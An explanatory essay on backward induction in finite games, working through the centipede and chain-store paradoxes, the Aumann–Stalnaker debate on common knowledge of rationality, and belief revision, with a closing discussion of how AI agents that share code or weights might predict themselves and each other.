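# Backward induction in finite games between AI agents that predict themselves and each other

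## Finite games, backward induction and the two paradoxes

Backward induction is a way of solving a game that has a definite last move. The solver finds the best choice at the last move, assumes it will be made, finds the best choice at the move before, and so on back to the first move. Economists use the method to study bargaining and competition between firms, and in most games its results are unsurprising. In a few games, though, the solution is for the players to stop immediately, or to betray each other in every round, even though both would do better if they kept cooperating. Game theorists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether ideally rational players would behave like this.

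AI agents raise the question in a new form because a program may be able to forecast its own later moves by running its decision procedure ahead of time. It may also be able to forecast the moves of an opponent whose code it shares or can read. Such forecasts could strengthen the backward argument by supplying knowledge it requires, or they could undercut it, depending on what exactly the argument assumes.

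### Trees, strategies and equilibria

A finite game of perfect information can be drawn as a tree. At each branching point, or position, one player chooses a branch, and each end point gives every player a payoff. "Perfect information" means that players know all earlier moves when their turn comes, which rules out secret and simultaneous moves. The payoffs include everything a player cares about, so if Ann takes pleasure in Bob's success, her payoffs already reflect that.

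*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974), a working paper published as a journal article in 1978, describes a chain store and its local competitors. The simplest version has one town and one competitor. The competitor either enters the market or stays out. If it enters, the store either accommodates it or starts a price war. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal 1981) lists payoffs for this game. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If it enters and the store accommodates it, each gets 2. If the store starts a price war, both get 0.

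A player's strategy specifies a move at every position where that player would have to act, including positions that play never reaches. "Fight if the competitor enters" is a strategy for the store even if the competitor stays out and the store never acts. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

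The one-town game has two such equilibria. In one, the competitor enters and the store accommodates. In the other, the competitor stays out because the store's strategy is to fight. The second is an equilibrium because the competitor would drop from 1 to 0 by entering, and the store gets 5 whatever it would have done after an entry. But if the competitor did enter, the store would get 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, so it would do better not to carry out its threat. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, call such threats "not credible" and explain that Selten devised a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, to exclude them. It requires the strategies to be best replies to each other from every position in the tree, whether or not play reaches it. Only the equilibrium with entry and accommodation qualifies.

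Backward induction finds these equilibria. Apt and Simon write it as a short algorithm that takes any position whose branches all lead directly to end points, selects the best branch for the player who moves there, and replaces the position with that branch's payoffs. The algorithm repeats these steps until the tree has shrunk to a single point. They prove that its possible runs produce exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. Different runs can give different answers only where some player is indifferent between two outcomes, so a game without such ties has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

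### A four-move centipede game

Rosenthal also introduced the game that has become the standard test of the method. He called it Example 3. Later writers named it the centipede game because its tree is drawn as a long row of positions, with an exit hanging like a leg from each. Two players alternate. At each turn the mover can take the larger share and end play, or pass and let the total grow. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, analysed a family of games that includes the four-move version with the payoffs below. Ann moves first and third, Bob second and fourth.

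The payoffs to Ann and Bob are (2,1) if Ann takes at move 1, (1,4) if Bob takes at move 2, (4,3) if Ann takes at move 3, (3,6) if Bob takes at move 4, and (6,5) if both pass throughout.

The solution starts with Bob's last decision, at move 4. He gets 6 by taking and 5 by passing, so he takes. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by taking but only 3 by passing, because Bob would then take, so she takes. The same comparison applies at moves 2 and 1.

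| Move | Player | Payoff from taking | Payoff from passing, given the later choices | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bob | 6 | 5 | Take |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 | Take |
| 2 | Bob | 4 | 3 | Take |
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 | Take |

Ann takes immediately, and the game ends at (2,1). The backward-induction path, the moves the players actually make, is one move long. The full solution contains four instructions, three of them for positions that play never reaches.

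Nash equilibrium is a weaker test than subgame perfection, but it also rules out cooperation. Each player has three materially different ways of playing, which give the following payoffs.

| | Bob takes at 2 | Bob passes at 2, takes at 4 | Bob always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Ann passes at 1, takes at 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Ann always passes | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 6, 5 |

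In every cell except the top left, at least one player would do better by switching. From (6,5), for instance, Bob would switch to taking at move 4. Ann would respond by taking at move 3, Bob by taking at move 2, and Ann by taking at move 1. Rosenthal observed that in his longer example, too, every Nash equilibrium has the first player stopping immediately. In the four-move game, subgame perfection only adds a requirement about moves 3 and 4, which Nash equilibrium leaves open.

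*A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) separates two features of the payoffs that produce the puzzle. Let *u(k)* be the payoff that the player moving at move *t* would get if the game ended at move *k*, counting the end point after the last pass as one further move. The "individualistic motive" is the condition that *u(t)* > *u(t+1)*: the mover would rather end the game now than have the opponent end it next. The "cooperative motive" is the condition that *u(t)* < *u(t+2)*: the mover would rather have the game end two moves later than end it now. Ann's payoffs across the five end points are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, and Bob's are 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. Each player's payoff falls at the end point just after that player's turn, then rises above its earlier level at the next end point, if there is one.

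Kaneko and Ishikawa prove that the individualistic motive alone is necessary and sufficient for a solution in which every player takes at every decision point. The cooperative motive does not affect the solution, only how much the players lose by following it. That loss can be large in a long game. In their hundred-move example, stopping at once gives each player 2, while passing to the end would give each of them 202.

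### Unravelling in repeated games

The centipede game is fairly artificial, but the same reasoning applies to more familiar situations. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0.

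Suppose the same two players play ten rounds, and both know from the start that round 10 is the last. They move simultaneously within each round, so this is not strictly a game of perfect information, but both begin each round knowing everything that has happened so far. In round 10 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. In round 9 cooperating can't earn any goodwill, because both players will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Round 10 adds 1 to every possible payoff in round 9, which doesn't change the comparison between cooperating and defecting. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, with later rounds adding 2 in round 8 and 9 in round 1. The players therefore defect in all ten rounds and get 10 each, while steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

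Backward induction requires players to know which round is last, because the reasoning starts there. Theory treats a long finite contest quite differently from an endless one. Rosenthal was suspicious of this sharp contrast because he thought a real firm's early conduct should hardly differ between the two.

In Selten's full chain-store game, a store faces one potential competitor in each of twenty towns, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter. In town 20 the store has nobody left to deter, so it accommodates. The competitor there can work this out and will enter regardless of what happened in town 19, so a price war in town 19 would achieve nothing either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, so all twenty competitors enter, the store accommodates every one, and it earns 40 in total. Intuitively, though, the store should fight the first few entrants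 to deter the rest. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, works out what this might be worth. If fighting the first seven entrants kept the next nine out, those nine towns alone would bring in 45. Backward induction rules this out because, with full information and shared rationality, the competitors already know that the store is not a predator and learn nothing from the fighting.

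### The practical paradox and the logical paradox

Discussions of "the backward induction paradox" often run two different complaints together. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, pull them apart.

The practical paradox is that the players do badly. In the four-move game, every outcome from move 3 onwards (4,3; 3,6; or 6,5) is better for both Ann and Bob than the (2,1) they get. Fourny and colleagues trace this version of the paradox to the philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden, who pointed out in 1989 that a player in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma might well do better with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Selten had reported a similar discomfort about the chain store game. He said that he would follow the deterrence strategy himself, and that mathematically trained people grant that the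 induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior" (quoted by Kaneko and Ishikawa). People in experiments also seldom stop at the first move.

None of this is contradictory, because choices that are sensible for each player can produce a poor result for everyone, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

The logical paradox concerns the reasoning itself, and it would remain even if nobody minded ending at (2,1). It arises from assuming common knowledge of rationality: all players are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. Under that assumption, Ann takes at move 1 because of what Bob would do at move 2, which depends on what she would do at move 3, which depends on what Bob would do at move 4. But if Ann passed at move 1, common knowledge of rationality would have failed, and the predictions about moves 2 to 4 would no longer be justified.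 *Keep 'hoping' for rationality* (Baltag, Smets and Zvesper, 2009) describes the difficulty this way: the reasoner first assumes that players choose rationally at the last positions in the tree, then a few steps later discards those same positions as incompatible with rationality.

Suppose Bob unexpectedly finds himself at move 2. Pacuit and Roy give two possible explanations in lecture slides on a similar three-move game. Either Ann lacked the confidence in Bob's reasoning that the theory attributes to her, or she made a mistake. In both cases, rationality was not common knowledge, and Bob has to decide what to expect at move 3 from someone who has just departed from the theory.

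That last step matters only because Ann moves again. If four strangers made the four moves, Bob would learn nothing about the person at move 3 from a surprising pass by the person at move 1. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim, 2022) formalizes this with a procedure for eliminating strategies, in which a player may learn about an opponent from that opponent's own past moves but not from anyone else's. Only the backward-induction strategies survive if each player moves once and there are no relevant ties, but other outcomes can survive if players move more than once.

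Theorists disagree about how serious the logical paradox is. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, lists critics from the late 1980s, including Philip Reny, Ken Binmore and Cristina Bicchieri, who held that the assumptions behind backward induction are implausible and perhaps incoherent. Aumann considers the objection unsound, and adds that in the centipede game a proof can avoid it by referring only to positions that the players actually reach. Kaneko and Ishikawa deny that there is a logical paradox in the strict sense, since the theory does not entail a contradiction in the way that Russell's paradox does. They see the whole problem as a conflict between an authoritative theory and the people who decline to follow it. This describes Selten's complaint well but is less helpful for Bob at move 2. He needs to believe something about Ann, and the backward solution does not explain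 how play reached him.

### Prediction, choice and the premises

Saying that the backward argument "binds" an agent can mean that it determines what an observer should predict, or that it determines what the agent should choose.

An observer who is certain that Ann and Bob satisfy every premise should predict that Ann takes at move 1. Ann's own decision depends on her opinion of Bob. Let *p* be her probability that Bob passes at move 2. If she passes now and plans to take at move 3, her expected payoff is 1 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 1 + 3*p*. This is more than the 2 she would get by taking now whenever *p* is above one third. So Ann can accept that the argument is valid, doubt that Bob fits its premises, and reasonably pass. This is consistent with Aumann's theorems, which are conditional. As Fourny and colleagues note, Aumann does not claim that common knowledge of rationality obtains, or that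 it should.

It can also be possible to predict a program's move when the argument doesn't show which move it should choose. Someone who has read the program's code, or watched it play a thousand games, may know that it takes at move 1 without assuming anything about its rationality, but that knowledge doesn't give the program a reason to take.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each of an agent's possible moves after every history of play. Ann's policy in the four-move game consists of two numbers, her probabilities of taking at move 1 and at move 3. A strategy in the earlier sense is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. A self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own later moves, and it is accurate if the moves match it. Ann makes one if, at move 1, she predicts what she would do at move 3.

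A re-optimising agent chooses afresh at each position and is not bound by an earlier plan. This can leave it worse off. Suppose that Ann could bind herself to pass at move 3, and that Bob knew it. Bob would then pass at move 2 and take at move 4, getting 6 instead of 4, and Ann would get 3 instead of 2. A re-optimising Ann cannot get this outcome. At move 3 she would take, because taking gives her 4 and passing gives her 3. Bob foresees this and takes at move 2.

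The backward solution treats both players as re-optimising agents, and it rests on six further premises. One is shared rationality. Ann must know at move 3 that Bob will choose well at move 4, Bob must know at move 2 that she will know this, and so on. *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* (Balkenborg and Winter, 1997) shows that players need such knowledge only about those who move later, though the chain of knowledge must still be as long as the tree. Another premise is that players keep this confidence even after passes that no rational player was supposed to make. *Grappling With the Centipede* presents the implausibility of this premise as the standard objection to backward induction.

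Ann and Bob must each predict themselves because both have later moves of their own. According to *Decision-making and the backward induction argument*, the traditional argument for constant defection assumes that players believe they will themselves be rational in later rounds, an assumption that Pettit and Sugden regard as unjustified. The argument also requires certainty, and Rosenthal thought that nobody can ever predict another player's moves with certainty. He devised his centipede example to show how small doubts near the end of a game can grow as players reason back to the start. The argument requires unlimited foresight as well. In *Backward induction and beliefs about oneself*, Bacharach (1992) argues that people form beliefs about beliefs only to a limited depth, and that this limit threatens backward reasoning even for a person deciding alone.

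The remaining premise is that the players' choices are independent. Each player holds the other's strategy fixed while looking for a best reply, so Ann's passing at move 1 has no bearing on what kind of player Bob is. Fourny and colleagues reject this premise and build a theory of rational play without it. Of all the premises, this one also looks most doubtful if Ann and Bob are two copies of one program.

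## What common knowledge of rationality does and does not prove

Shared rationality has had more formal study than any other premise of backward induction. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that players who have common knowledge of rationality follow the backward-induction path. A year later, Robert Stalnaker published a model in which players have common knowledge of rationality and leave that path. Both proofs are sound, but Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about what a player may believe at a position that play never reaches. Bob has to settle the same question if Ann passes.

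### Aumann's proof from the last move

Aumann's model, as Apt and Simon set it out, is a collection of states. Each state fixes a full strategy for every player, so it settles what Ann and Bob would do at all four moves, whether or not play gets that far. Ann knows a fact if it holds in every state that she cannot distinguish from the actual one. The actual state is always among these, so whatever Ann knows is true, unlike an ordinary belief, which can be wrong. The model also assumes that players know their own strategies.

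A player is rational at a position unless she knows of another strategy that would give her a higher payoff from there onwards. This definition is undemanding because she doesn't need to hold any probabilities or maximise anything. Substantive rationality requires her to be rational at all of her positions, including those that she knows play will not reach.

Aumann used chess to explain what it means to choose well at a position that never arises. Under a standard reading in logic, the sentence "If White pushes his pawn, Black's queen is trapped" is true whenever White leaves the pawn alone. Aumann wanted a reading on which we ignore White's actual move, imagine that he pushes the pawn, and check whether Black's queen can escape. Bilal (2019) points out in *Counterfactual conditional analysis using the Centipede Game* that the theorem fails under the standard logical reading, because any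 move at an unreached position would then count as rational.

The theorem covers games of perfect information in which no player is indifferent between outcomes in a way that matters. If the players have common knowledge of substantive rationality, their strategies are the backward-induction strategies.

In the four-move game, Bob plans to take at move 4 in every state where he and Ann have this common knowledge. He knows his own strategy, so if he planned to pass, he would know that taking would give him a higher payoff, and he would not be rational at that move. When something is common knowledge, each player knows that it is, so Ann knows that Bob would take at move 4.

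Ann therefore knows that passing at move 3 would give her less, so, being rational, she plans to take. Bob knows this and plans to take at move 2. Ann knows that too, so she takes at move 1. The proof determines all four instructions, not only Ann's first move.

At move 1, the argument assumes that Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob is rational at move 4. That is three layers of knowledge, and a hundred-move game would need ninety-nine. Balkenborg and Winter showed that the layers concern only later moves, so Bob at move 2 need not think that Ann chose well at move 1.

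Common knowledge of rationality is a coherent assumption within Aumann's model, although some critics have called it incoherent. Apt and Simon repeat Aumann's observation that a model with a single state satisfies it if everyone has the backward-induction strategy in that state. Ann and Bob then know each other's strategies completely, and neither has a better strategy at any position.

### A proof that uses only the positions play reaches

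Much of the criticism concerned the requirement that players choose well at positions they know they will never face. Material rationality requires players to choose well only at positions they actually reach.

In most games, common knowledge of material rationality is too weak to yield backward induction. The one-town chain-store game, for example, has an equilibrium in which the store's threat keeps the competitor out. The competitor has chosen well given the threat, and the store has made no bad choice because it never has to act. Both can have common knowledge that they are materially rational, yet backward induction predicts entry.

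The centipede game is an exception. Aumann's 1998 paper proves that if Ann and Bob have common knowledge, at the start, that both will choose well at every move play reaches, then Ann takes at move 1. The proof is by contradiction. If the latest move that play could reach under this assumption came after move 1, the player one move earlier would have made a mistake by not taking.

| Furthest move that play can reach | Player one move earlier | What that player gets by passing | What that player could have had by taking |
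|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ann, at move 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Bob, at move 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | Ann, at move 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the furthest move that play can reach under the assumption is move 3. Then in some state consistent with the assumption, Bob passes at move 2 and Ann moves again. Both players know that play never goes beyond move 3, so Bob knows that Ann will take there and leave him with 3, when he could have had 4 by taking at move 2. He has knowingly made a worse choice at a position that play reached, which contradicts his material rationality. The same reasoning rules out move 2. Ruling out move 4 takes an extra step, because play could end there whether Bob takes or passes, but he takes because he is rational at that move. Only move 1 is left, so Ann takes immediately.

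This conclusion is narrower than the 1995 one because it fixes Ann's first move but mostly leaves open what Bob would do at move 2. A rational Ann who takes at move 1 must think it possible that Bob would take at move 2, because if she knew he would pass, she would pass too and take 4 at move 3. The theorem implies that she thinks this but doesn't give her a reason to.

Aumann's 1998 theorem also requires players to choose well given what they know when they move. If they only have to choose well given what they knew at the start, the result fails, and both players can pass. In Aumann's three-move version of the game, passing at move 3 leads straight to (3,6). At the start, Bob cannot tell whether Ann plans to pass at move 1 and take at move 3, or to take at move 1 and pass at move 3 if it is reached. Bob plans to pass at move 2. Given what he knows at the start, this is not a mistake, because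 Ann might be the kind of player who would pass at move 3 and give him 6. But if he reaches move 2, he has seen Ann pass, so he knows that she will take next, and passing would be a clear mistake.

### What Ann's pass reveals

The critics Rabinowicz lists, including Pettit, Sugden, Binmore, Reny and Bicchieri, were more interested in what happens if Ann passes anyway. Bob may then doubt that she is rational. Let *q* be his probability that she would pass again. If he passes now, planning to take at move 4, he expects 3(1 − *q*) + 6*q* = 3 + 3*q*. When *q* is above one third, this is more than the 4 he gets by taking now. If Ann can foresee this much doubt, she has a good reason to pass on her first move.

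But Bob doesn't have to conclude that Ann is irrational. If she is careless, she might well pass again, which could justify passing now. If she is rational and only doubted his confidence in her, she will take at move 3, so Bob should take now. Common knowledge of rationality can't help Bob choose between these replies, because that assumption has just failed.

Reny developed this into a formal limit on what players can believe. If Ann and Bob still had common belief in rationality at move 2, they would both expect Bob to take, and then Ann's pass could not have been rational. So in games like this one, players cannot hold this common belief at every position. Pettit and Sugden made a similar point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates in the first round ends the common belief that was supposed to guarantee defection in every later round. According to Bilal,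 Reny and Bicchieri both concluded that players who rely on common knowledge of rationality cannot work out their best strategy after someone deviates.

In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises, but objects that the theorem derives Ann's decision to take without referring to her beliefs about what would happen if she passed. Binmore argues that rational players stay on the backward-induction path because of what they think would happen if they left it. Since leaving would be irrational, a model that doesn't cover irrational play is "missing something important".

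Binmore prefers a different equilibrium of the centipede game. In the four-move version, Ann takes at move 1, and Bob would pass at move 2 with probability one third. Passing would bring Ann 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, the same as taking, so it would be just as rational. Bob's plan doesn't lower his payoff, because play never reaches him. But if he did have to move, he would be willing to randomise only if he thought Ann had a one-third chance of passing again. The equilibrium shows that Bob's doubt about Ann is enough to make her pass reasonable, but not that he ought to have that doubt.

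Aumann replied in 1996 by distinguishing rationality from common knowledge of it. He agreed that a rational player may pass, even for much of the game, if she expects her opponent to do the same. A pass therefore shows only that common knowledge of rationality was absent, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. He also accused Binmore of a logical error. One can't refute a proof that *p* implies *q* by assuming *p*, supposing that *q* might be false anyway, and concluding that *p* must be false too. Binmore denied that this was his argument and asked how anyone can call it rational to stay on the path without an account of what would happen off it.

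Aumann is right about the theorem, and no number of passes can refute it. But Ann faces Binmore's question, because she has to act on some opinion of how Bob would react to a pass. She can use the theorem only if she already knows enough about Bob to predict that reaction.

### Stalnaker's counterexample

Stalnaker made the role of hypothetical beliefs precise with a game in which Ann and Bob always get equal payoffs. Ann moves first and third, Bob moves second, and each move is a choice between stopping the game and continuing. Both players get 2 if the game stops at move 1, 1 if it stops at move 2, 0 if it stops at move 3, and 3 if nobody stops. Backward induction therefore recommends continuing at every move. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) work through each of the five states in a model of this game.

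| State | Ann at move 1 | Bob at move 2 | Ann at move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| 2 | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| 3 | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| 4 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 5 | Continue | Continue | Stop |

Ann always knows which state is the actual one. So does Bob, except that he cannot tell state 2 from state 3.

Let state 1 be the actual state. Ann stops immediately and both get 2. She is right to stop, because she knows that Bob would stop at move 2 and leave her with 1. Bob's plan to stop there is irrational by Aumann's definition, because in state 1 he knows that Ann would continue at move 3, and so he knows that continuing at move 2 would bring him 3 instead of 1. The example therefore does not contradict Aumann's theorem.

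Stalnaker judges the plan by what Bob would believe if he had to move. Ann would have to have continued at move 1, and the nearest state in which she does so, with the rest of the strategies unchanged, is state 2. In state 2 Bob can't rule out state 3, where Ann stops at move 3 and leaves him with nothing, so he doesn't know that stopping for a sure 1 is worse than continuing. Ann's plan for move 3 passes the same test, since continuing there gives her 3 and stopping gives her 0. By this standard, both players are rational at every position and have common knowledge of it, yet they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3.

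Bob's loss of confidence is understandable. He was going to stop at move 2, so Ann would hurt herself by continuing at move 1. If she continued anyway, he might reasonably wonder whether she would do something equally foolish at move 3.

*Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2000) constructs a single model in which both theorems hold. It adds a rule that picks, for any state and any position, the nearest state in which play reaches that position. Stalnaker's example satisfies three conditions on this rule. First, play must reach the position in the chosen state. Second, if play already reaches the position in the original state, the rule must choose that state. Third, all strategies must be the same in both states from the position onwards.

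Halpern proves that common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense implies backward induction if a fourth condition holds. When a player imagines being at a position, he must not start to consider possible any course of later play that he had ruled out. Bob violates this condition because he is sure in state 1 that Ann would continue at move 3, but isn't sure in state 2. Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as the special case in which the players' knowledge about later play doesn't change.

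The disagreement is therefore about whether an imagined surprise may change a player's beliefs about later moves. Fixed beliefs make sense if Bob has a guarantee of Ann's later moves that doesn't depend on her earlier ones, but less sense if he is judging her character from her conduct, as people usually do.

Aumann's 1998 theorem on the centipede game assumes nothing about unreached positions. If the players have the common knowledge of rationality it requires, Ann still takes at move 1, however Bob would have revised his beliefs had she passed. On Stalnaker's approach, the rest of the solution may fail, because Bob might be disposed to pass at move 2 after a surprise, so long as Ann doesn't know that he would.

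### Knowledge and revisable belief

All of this depends on knowledge that cannot be mistaken. Aumann warns that his 1998 theorem requires this absolute certainty, and that a belief with probability 1 is not enough. The difference changes the result for the four-move game.

Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, consider players who have common certainty of rationality, meaning that each gives probability 1 to the other being rational, probability 1 to the other being certain of this player's rationality, and so on. To find the strategies this permits, one first deletes every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. One then repeatedly deletes strictly dominated strategies, for which some alternative, possibly a random mixture, always does better.

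In the four-move game, the first step removes only Bob's strategy of always passing, because taking at move 4 is never worse and sometimes better. The next step removes Ann's strategy of always passing, because she does better on average by taking at move 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise passing at move 1 and taking at move 3. If Bob takes at move 2, this mixture earns her an average of 1.25, compared with 1 from always passing. If he passes at move 2 and takes at move 4, it earns her an average of 3.5, compared with 3. The process removes no other strategies, so Ann may still take at move 1 or wait until move 3, and Bob may still take at move 2 or wait until move 4.

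The game can end at (4,3) between players who are certain of each other's rationality. Suppose Bob begins certain that Ann will take at move 1, but she passes. He had given this probability zero, and the rules of probability don't determine what he should believe after such an event. He may now decide that she is likely to pass again, and pass at move 2 so that he can take at move 4. If Ann thought this reaction likely enough, her pass was rational, and she now takes at move 3 and gets 4. Bob's initial certainty was wrong, which can't happen in Aumann's model, because there Bob cannot know that Ann will take unless she does.

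Dekel and Gul regard common certainty as the most natural assumption for games played over time. If they are right, backward induction needs further support, and its defenders have looked for a condition on belief that provides it without requiring infallible knowledge.

One proposal is that common belief in rationality holds at the start and lapses only after an irrational move. Suppose Ann's pass at move 1 were rational, so that the belief survived it. If Bob's pass at move 2 were also rational, the belief would survive that too, and Ann would take at move 3 because she would still expect Bob to take at move 4. Bob can work this out, so his pass would not be rational, and he would take at move 2 instead. Ann can work that out, so her pass would not be rational either. The argument allows players to stop believing that someone is rational after an irrational move, but it requires Bob to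 keep believing that Ann is rational whenever her pass was in fact rational, and he sees only the pass. In the story that ended at (4,3), Ann passed for a good reason and Bob still lost confidence in her rationality.

Asheim (1999), in *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, replaces the players' shared belief that everyone chooses rationally with a shared belief that everyone's preferences are consistent. Consistency concerns how players rank their options, not what they choose, so an unexpected choice is easier to reconcile with a belief in consistent preferences.

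Baltag, Smets and Zvesper instead define rationality so that it concerns only the choices a player still has to make, so a player who has made mistakes can still be rational. Bob can regard Ann's pass as a mistake and consistently expect her to choose well from now on. They call a belief stable if a player would keep it throughout the game, whatever moves the players made. If players are rational and have common knowledge that everyone stably believes in everyone's rationality, they follow the backward-induction path. Players need only believe in each other's rationality, but they must *know* that this belief is stable. A strong belief, by contrast, lasts only until observed moves contradict it.

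Stable belief removes the contradiction from Bob's position at move 2, but it doesn't show that he should still expect Ann to play rationally after she passes. He loses nothing by ignoring her pass if it was a random slip. But if it came from a persistent flaw in her reasoning, he would be ignoring his best evidence about what she will do at move 3.

### Common knowledge between AI agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes common knowledge as a fact that is "completely transparent" to all the players. Two people come close to this when they hear an announcement and see each other hear it. For two AI agents, the nearest equivalent might be a message from a trusted operator that tells both which program each is running and that both have received the message.

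Suppose the message is true, and Ann and Bob are copies of one program. They now have common knowledge that they are alike, but not yet that they are rational, since a program that foolishly passes at move 4 will do so in every copy. Ann also has to know that the program would take at move 4 in Bob's role. Bob has to know that the program in Ann's role would have worked this out by move 3, and Ann has to know that he knows.

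A simple deterministic program could establish all this by running itself on the later positions. At move 1 it would compute its choice at move 2, which would require computing its choice at move 3, and then at move 4. Each step concerns a later position, so the computation ends. In this case identical code would supply the knowledge that Aumann's proof uses, but only because the program chooses well and can check that it does.

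Now suppose that Bob reaches move 2 anyway. He can compute that the program takes at move 1, but Ann has just passed. Perhaps she is running different code, or a fault has corrupted her output, or the operator's message was false. If Bob's program ignores the history and solves the rest of the game afresh, he takes. This design builds Halpern's fourth condition into the software. If the program revises its beliefs about the opponent after a surprise, he may pass, as he might in Stalnaker's account. Which design is better depends on how likely each explanation is and what each implies about move 3, so logic alone doesn't settle it.

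Shared weights, the learned numerical parameters of a neural network, give even less assurance than identical code. Two agents with the same weights may have different instructions, memories and tools, and may choose their outputs partly at random. An agent can also share its opponent's weights without knowing what they would produce at a position neither agent has faced. And an agent will often be told in its instructions that its opponent is a copy, which could be false. The agent then has a belief, not knowledge, and a surprising move can overturn it, so the results about common certainty and stable belief fit its situation better than Aumann's theorems do.

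Identical code also leads to a different argument. If two copies must choose alike in a prisoner's dilemma, it seems that each should cooperate, since mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Dekel and Gul reject this reasoning for ordinary players, arguing that a player who considers deviating can't suppose that an assumption about her own behaviour would still hold if she deviated. Their objection is less convincing for copies, because the similarity comes from how the agents are built and not from an analysis of equilibrium.

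In one class of games, players may not need to know that their opponents are rational. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, July 2026) studies zero-sum games, in which two players choose simultaneously and one player's gain is the other's loss. It looks for a set of plausible actions for each player, both in the full game and in every smaller game that results from deleting actions. A player's plausible actions must all be best replies to a single belief about the opponent, and they must remain plausible when the players discard implausible ones. In almost all zero-sum games, these two conditions leave exactly the actions that players use in the game's only Nash equilibrium. The players still need a mutual understanding that judgments of plausibility persist in this way.

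This result doesn't cover the centipede game. The game's total payoff grows from 3 to 11, so it is far from zero-sum. It also contains ties that the theorem excludes, because all of Bob's strategies give him the same payoff if Ann takes at move 1. Brandl and Brandt also prove a looser result for every two-player game, which restricts each player's plausible actions to best replies to the opponent's strategy in some Nash equilibrium. That alone doesn't rule out a pass by Ann, since passing at move 1 and taking at move 3 is one of her best replies in the equilibrium that Binmore prefers.

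## How players read an unexpected move

If Ann unexpectedly passes at move 1, Bob still has to predict what she will do at move 3, and his prediction depends on how he revises his beliefs after the surprise. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, treats the rationality of a choice as depending on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them. Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, found that common belief in rationality before the game starts does not lead to backward induction without a further condition on the beliefs that players hold once they have seen some moves.

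Bob can read the pass as a slip and expect Ann to play well from now on, or he can read it as deliberate and predict her next move from what she might be aiming for. Game theorists call the second reading forward induction. In the four-move game, both readings lead Bob to take at move 2. In other games they lead him to opposite moves, and sometimes the choice of reading changes the outcome.

### Reading the move as a slip

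Selten introduced the "trembling hand" in 1975. In his model, every player has a small chance of making any available move by accident, and the solution is whatever sensible play approaches as that chance shrinks to zero. According to lecture slides from MIT, this helps because a bad choice at a position that play never reaches doesn't lower a player's payoff. But if every move has some chance of occurring, play can reach every position, so players must choose well at all of them.

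Suppose Ann's hand slips with probability 0.01 at each of her moves, independently of any earlier slips. At move 2, Bob knows that it has slipped once. The chance that it slips again at move 3 is still 0.01, so passing would bring him 3 × 0.99 + 6 × 0.01 = 3.03 on average. Taking brings him 4, so he takes.

In *Belief in the opponents' future rationality*, Perea (2014) states the slip reading as a condition on beliefs, without assuming accidental moves. Players have common belief in future rationality if, at every point in the game, they believe that their opponents will choose rationally now and later, believe that their opponents believe the same about others, and so on. The condition doesn't restrict what players believe about past moves, so Bob doesn't have to explain Ann's pass. In perfect-information games without relevant ties, it leads to exactly the backward-induction strategies,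 including the instructions for unreached positions.

Oddly, ignoring the past can make the order of moves matter even when neither player learns anything before choosing. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) compares three versions of a two-player game that differ only in who moves first, or whether both move at once. A player who moves second is allowed to believe that the opponent has already done something irrational, but not that the opponent will do so now or later. In Perea's example, one player has two acceptable choices when she moves second but only one when she moves first or simultaneously.

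### Reading the move as deliberate

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) formalizes the reading of an unexpected move as deliberate. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain at every position consistent with it. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he keeps believing it as long as some rational strategy would explain her moves.

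Ann's unexpected move usually has several possible explanations, and she has more insight in some than in others. Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore define degrees of strategic sophistication. At the first degree, a player is rational. At the second, she also strongly believes that her opponent is rational. At the third, she also strongly believes that he has reached the second degree, and if his moves rule that out, she falls back on believing that he is rational. Common strong belief in rationality continues this sequence without end. At each position, players credit their opponents with the highest degree of sophistication that the observed moves allow.

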